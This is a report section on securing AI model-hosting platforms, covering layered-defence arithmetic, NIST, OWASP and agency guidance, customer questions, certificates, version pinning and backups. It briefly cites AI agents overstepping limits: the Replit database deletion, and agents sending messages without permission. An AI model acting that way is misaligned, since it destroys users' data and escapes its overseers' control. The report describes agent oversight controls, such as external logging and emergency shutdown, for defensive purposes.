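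Now suppose that a tenth of the sandbox's 10,000 failures also disable the firewall, perhaps because the intruder gains a credential that can edit the firewall's rules. All 1,000 of those attempts get through. The firewall misses 90 of the other 9,000 by chance, so 1,090 attempts get through in total, or about one in 900. Two layers are still much better than one, but they let through almost 11 times as many attacks as multiplying the two failure rates would give.

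| Arrangement | Attempts that pass both layers, per million | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A tenth of sandbox failures disable the firewall | 1,090 | 1 in 917 |
| The same, with a firewall that otherwise fails a tenth as often | 1,009 | 1 in 991 |
| A hundredth of sandbox failures disable the firewall | 199 | 1 in 5,025 |

A much better firewall barely helps, because most of the damage comes from the shared weakness. Removing 90% of the shared weakness cuts successful attacks by more than 80%.

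An operator can find shared weaknesses by listing every credential, supplier and service each layer depends on and looking for any that appear under more than one layer. OpenAI's list of places to look includes shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. The operator can also switch off the first layer in a test environment and rerun the tests with only the second in place, because a second layer that has never worked alone may not work.

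None of these percentages comes from a real platform. Nobody has published how often layers fail together, and any fixed rate is doubtful because attackers adapt. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to repair than for promising customers a level of safety.

### What the guidance asks for, and what the law requires

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must use it, while for private companies it is voluntary unless a government contract requires it. NIST is preparing versions of the catalogue for AI, called overlays. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, adapted from a general baseline and accompanied by guidance.

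NIST's control overlays for single agents and groups of agents would be valuable to a hosting platform, but they aren't ready. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still lists them as proposals, and its only draft is an annotated outline from January 2026 about predictive AI, which mostly means models that classify or forecast. The most visible change in October was the name, which NIST changed to follow an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST also has a separate initiative on standards for agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the initiative asked for comments on security threats and on the identity and authorisation of agents, with guidance to follow.

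*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes ten risks, including misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, unexpected code execution and insecure communication between agents. It was published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The list gives engineers and auditors common names for these problems, but its categories can obscure what caused an incident. It places the Replit deletion under "rogue agents", although separate databases for development and live use would have prevented the loss however the agent behaved. Its entry on communication concerns forged messages that mislead agents, whereas in July the agents sent genuine messages without permission.

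| Guidance | Main advice on testing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays for agents | None yet | None yet |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Use the ten risks as a shared checklist | Voluntary |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Red teams, continuous evaluation, outside reviews of privileged systems | Advice |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Test recovery within a month, hold a tabletop exercise within a quarter | Voluntary |

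The six national agencies are the most cautious. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and never to give them broad access. An agent allowed to change a production database would seldom meet that standard. The agencies also want agents to have no write access to logs. A platform that follows this literally can't let a worker send its own log entries, so a program outside the worker has to record what the worker does. In a statement of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for regular red teaming and asked organisations to validate third-party tools.

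The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) responds most directly to the July intrusion. It came out on 27 July, after a meeting of nearly 700 security chiefs but before OpenAI's technical report. Much of its checklist is sound and quick to apply, including denying outgoing connections by default and giving the riskiest agents an independent emergency shutdown. One of its editors, Gadi Evron, goes further, saying that companies must put controls inside agents "rather than relying on external telemetry or sandboxing". That may suit a company's own agents, but a hosting platform can't put controls inside an agent that a stranger runs elsewhere.

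Most of this advice is for organisations that build or run agents. Less of it covers services that open strangers' files, and these services need older controls. The national agencies partly accept this, since they advise treating AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity.

In the EU, the GDPR requires companies that handle personal data to have a process for regularly testing their security measures, where the risk justifies it. NIS2 requires the companies it covers to have procedures for assessing whether their measures work. Neither law prescribes tests like the ten above, so a platform has to choose its own and be able to defend the choice to a regulator. A written promise to a customer can also be binding, so customers have good reason to get important answers into the contract.

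### Questions for a platform

A customer with private models or data should ask for evidence that could have turned out badly.

| Question | Useful answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which security tests did you fail this year? | Dates, causes and the results after repair | "We passed them all" |
| What separates my model from other customers' programs? | The type of boundary, and who shares a node | "Industry-standard isolation" |
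| Who can read the keys I store with you? | A short list of roles and programs, with a log of each use | "Your keys are encrypted" |
| Which outside companies hold my data? | Names, purposes and deletion dates | A link to a general privacy policy |
| When did you last restore a backup? | The date, the time it took and what staff compared | "We back up every day" |
| Who can stop an attack at 3 a.m. on a Sunday? | The result of the last unannounced drill | A written procedure |

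After an intrusion, the customer should also ask which logs existed, how far back they went and who examined them. A company that keeps private models at Hugging Face could reasonably ask the platform what the outside specialists concluded about its security policies, and request proof that an outsider has tested the repairs.

Large customers can insist on answers before they sign a contract, but someone with a free account has to rely on what the platform publishes and on the precautions below.

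### What a certificate shows

Platforms often answer such questions with a certificate. ISO 27001 certification means that an accredited auditor found a working system for managing security risks within a stated part of the company. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

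These documents are worth having because they show that someone outside the company has examined it, and a Type 2 report lists the exceptions the auditor found. The customer should ask for the full report and check that it covers the service in question, because a company can leave its newest product or its development machines out of scope. The report may also list controls that customers must operate themselves.

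A certificate doesn't show that the platform has no serious flaw, because auditors usually examine samples. If one of 500 accounts is in the wrong administrator group and an auditor checks 25 at random, the chance of finding it is 5%. A nightly automatic check of all 500 would find the misplaced account by morning, and would also have caught Hugging Face's connector account.

### Pinned versions and local copies

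A program that downloads a model by name normally gets the latest version, including any changes an intruder has made. To prevent this, a customer can pin the version by requesting a particular commit, which is a recorded state of the repository with an identifier calculated from its contents. Pinning to a branch or tag is weaker because someone can move it to different files.

Some models need code from another repository, and the customer should pin that code separately. The customer should also record each file's digest outside the platform and check every download against it, in case an intruder controls the platform.

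Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version was already malicious. It also stops updates, including security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions and move the pin, perhaps once a month.

A local copy also protects against deletion and outages. It should include the weights, the code, the settings, the licence and the exact versions of the software that loads them. Storing it is usually cheap. Twelve 50-gigabyte models take up 600 gigabytes, which costs about $12 a month at two cents a gigabyte. To check that the copy is complete, the customer can block a test machine's access to the platform and start the application on it. Programs often still need to fetch a small file that was left out of the copy.

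### Planning to lose the platform

A customer can lose access to a hosting platform for an hour because of an outage, or for a week while staff investigate an intrusion. The loss can be permanent if the platform closes, as Zeabur decided to do, or suspends the account. Price or policy changes can have a similar effect, and Hugging Face may have a new owner in 2027.

The biologist with the bird application could prepare in an afternoon. She would keep her recordings, model and code on her own disk, and give visitors a web address she owns, so she can point it at another host later. She would also list every key she has stored on the platform and where to revoke it. Once a year, she could start the application on another host and check that it still identifies a blackbird correctly.

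A company needs the same plan with deadlines. If its customers can tolerate only four hours without a service, it needs a second provider with the model already loaded. If they can tolerate a week, a tested local copy and a list of suitable providers may be enough. Keeping a model running at a second provider all the time roughly doubles its hosting bill, so few companies will want to do this for every model.

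The company should check where the second provider gets its models. If that provider downloads them from the Hub each time a server starts, both services depend on the Hub, and the backup may fail when the company needs it.
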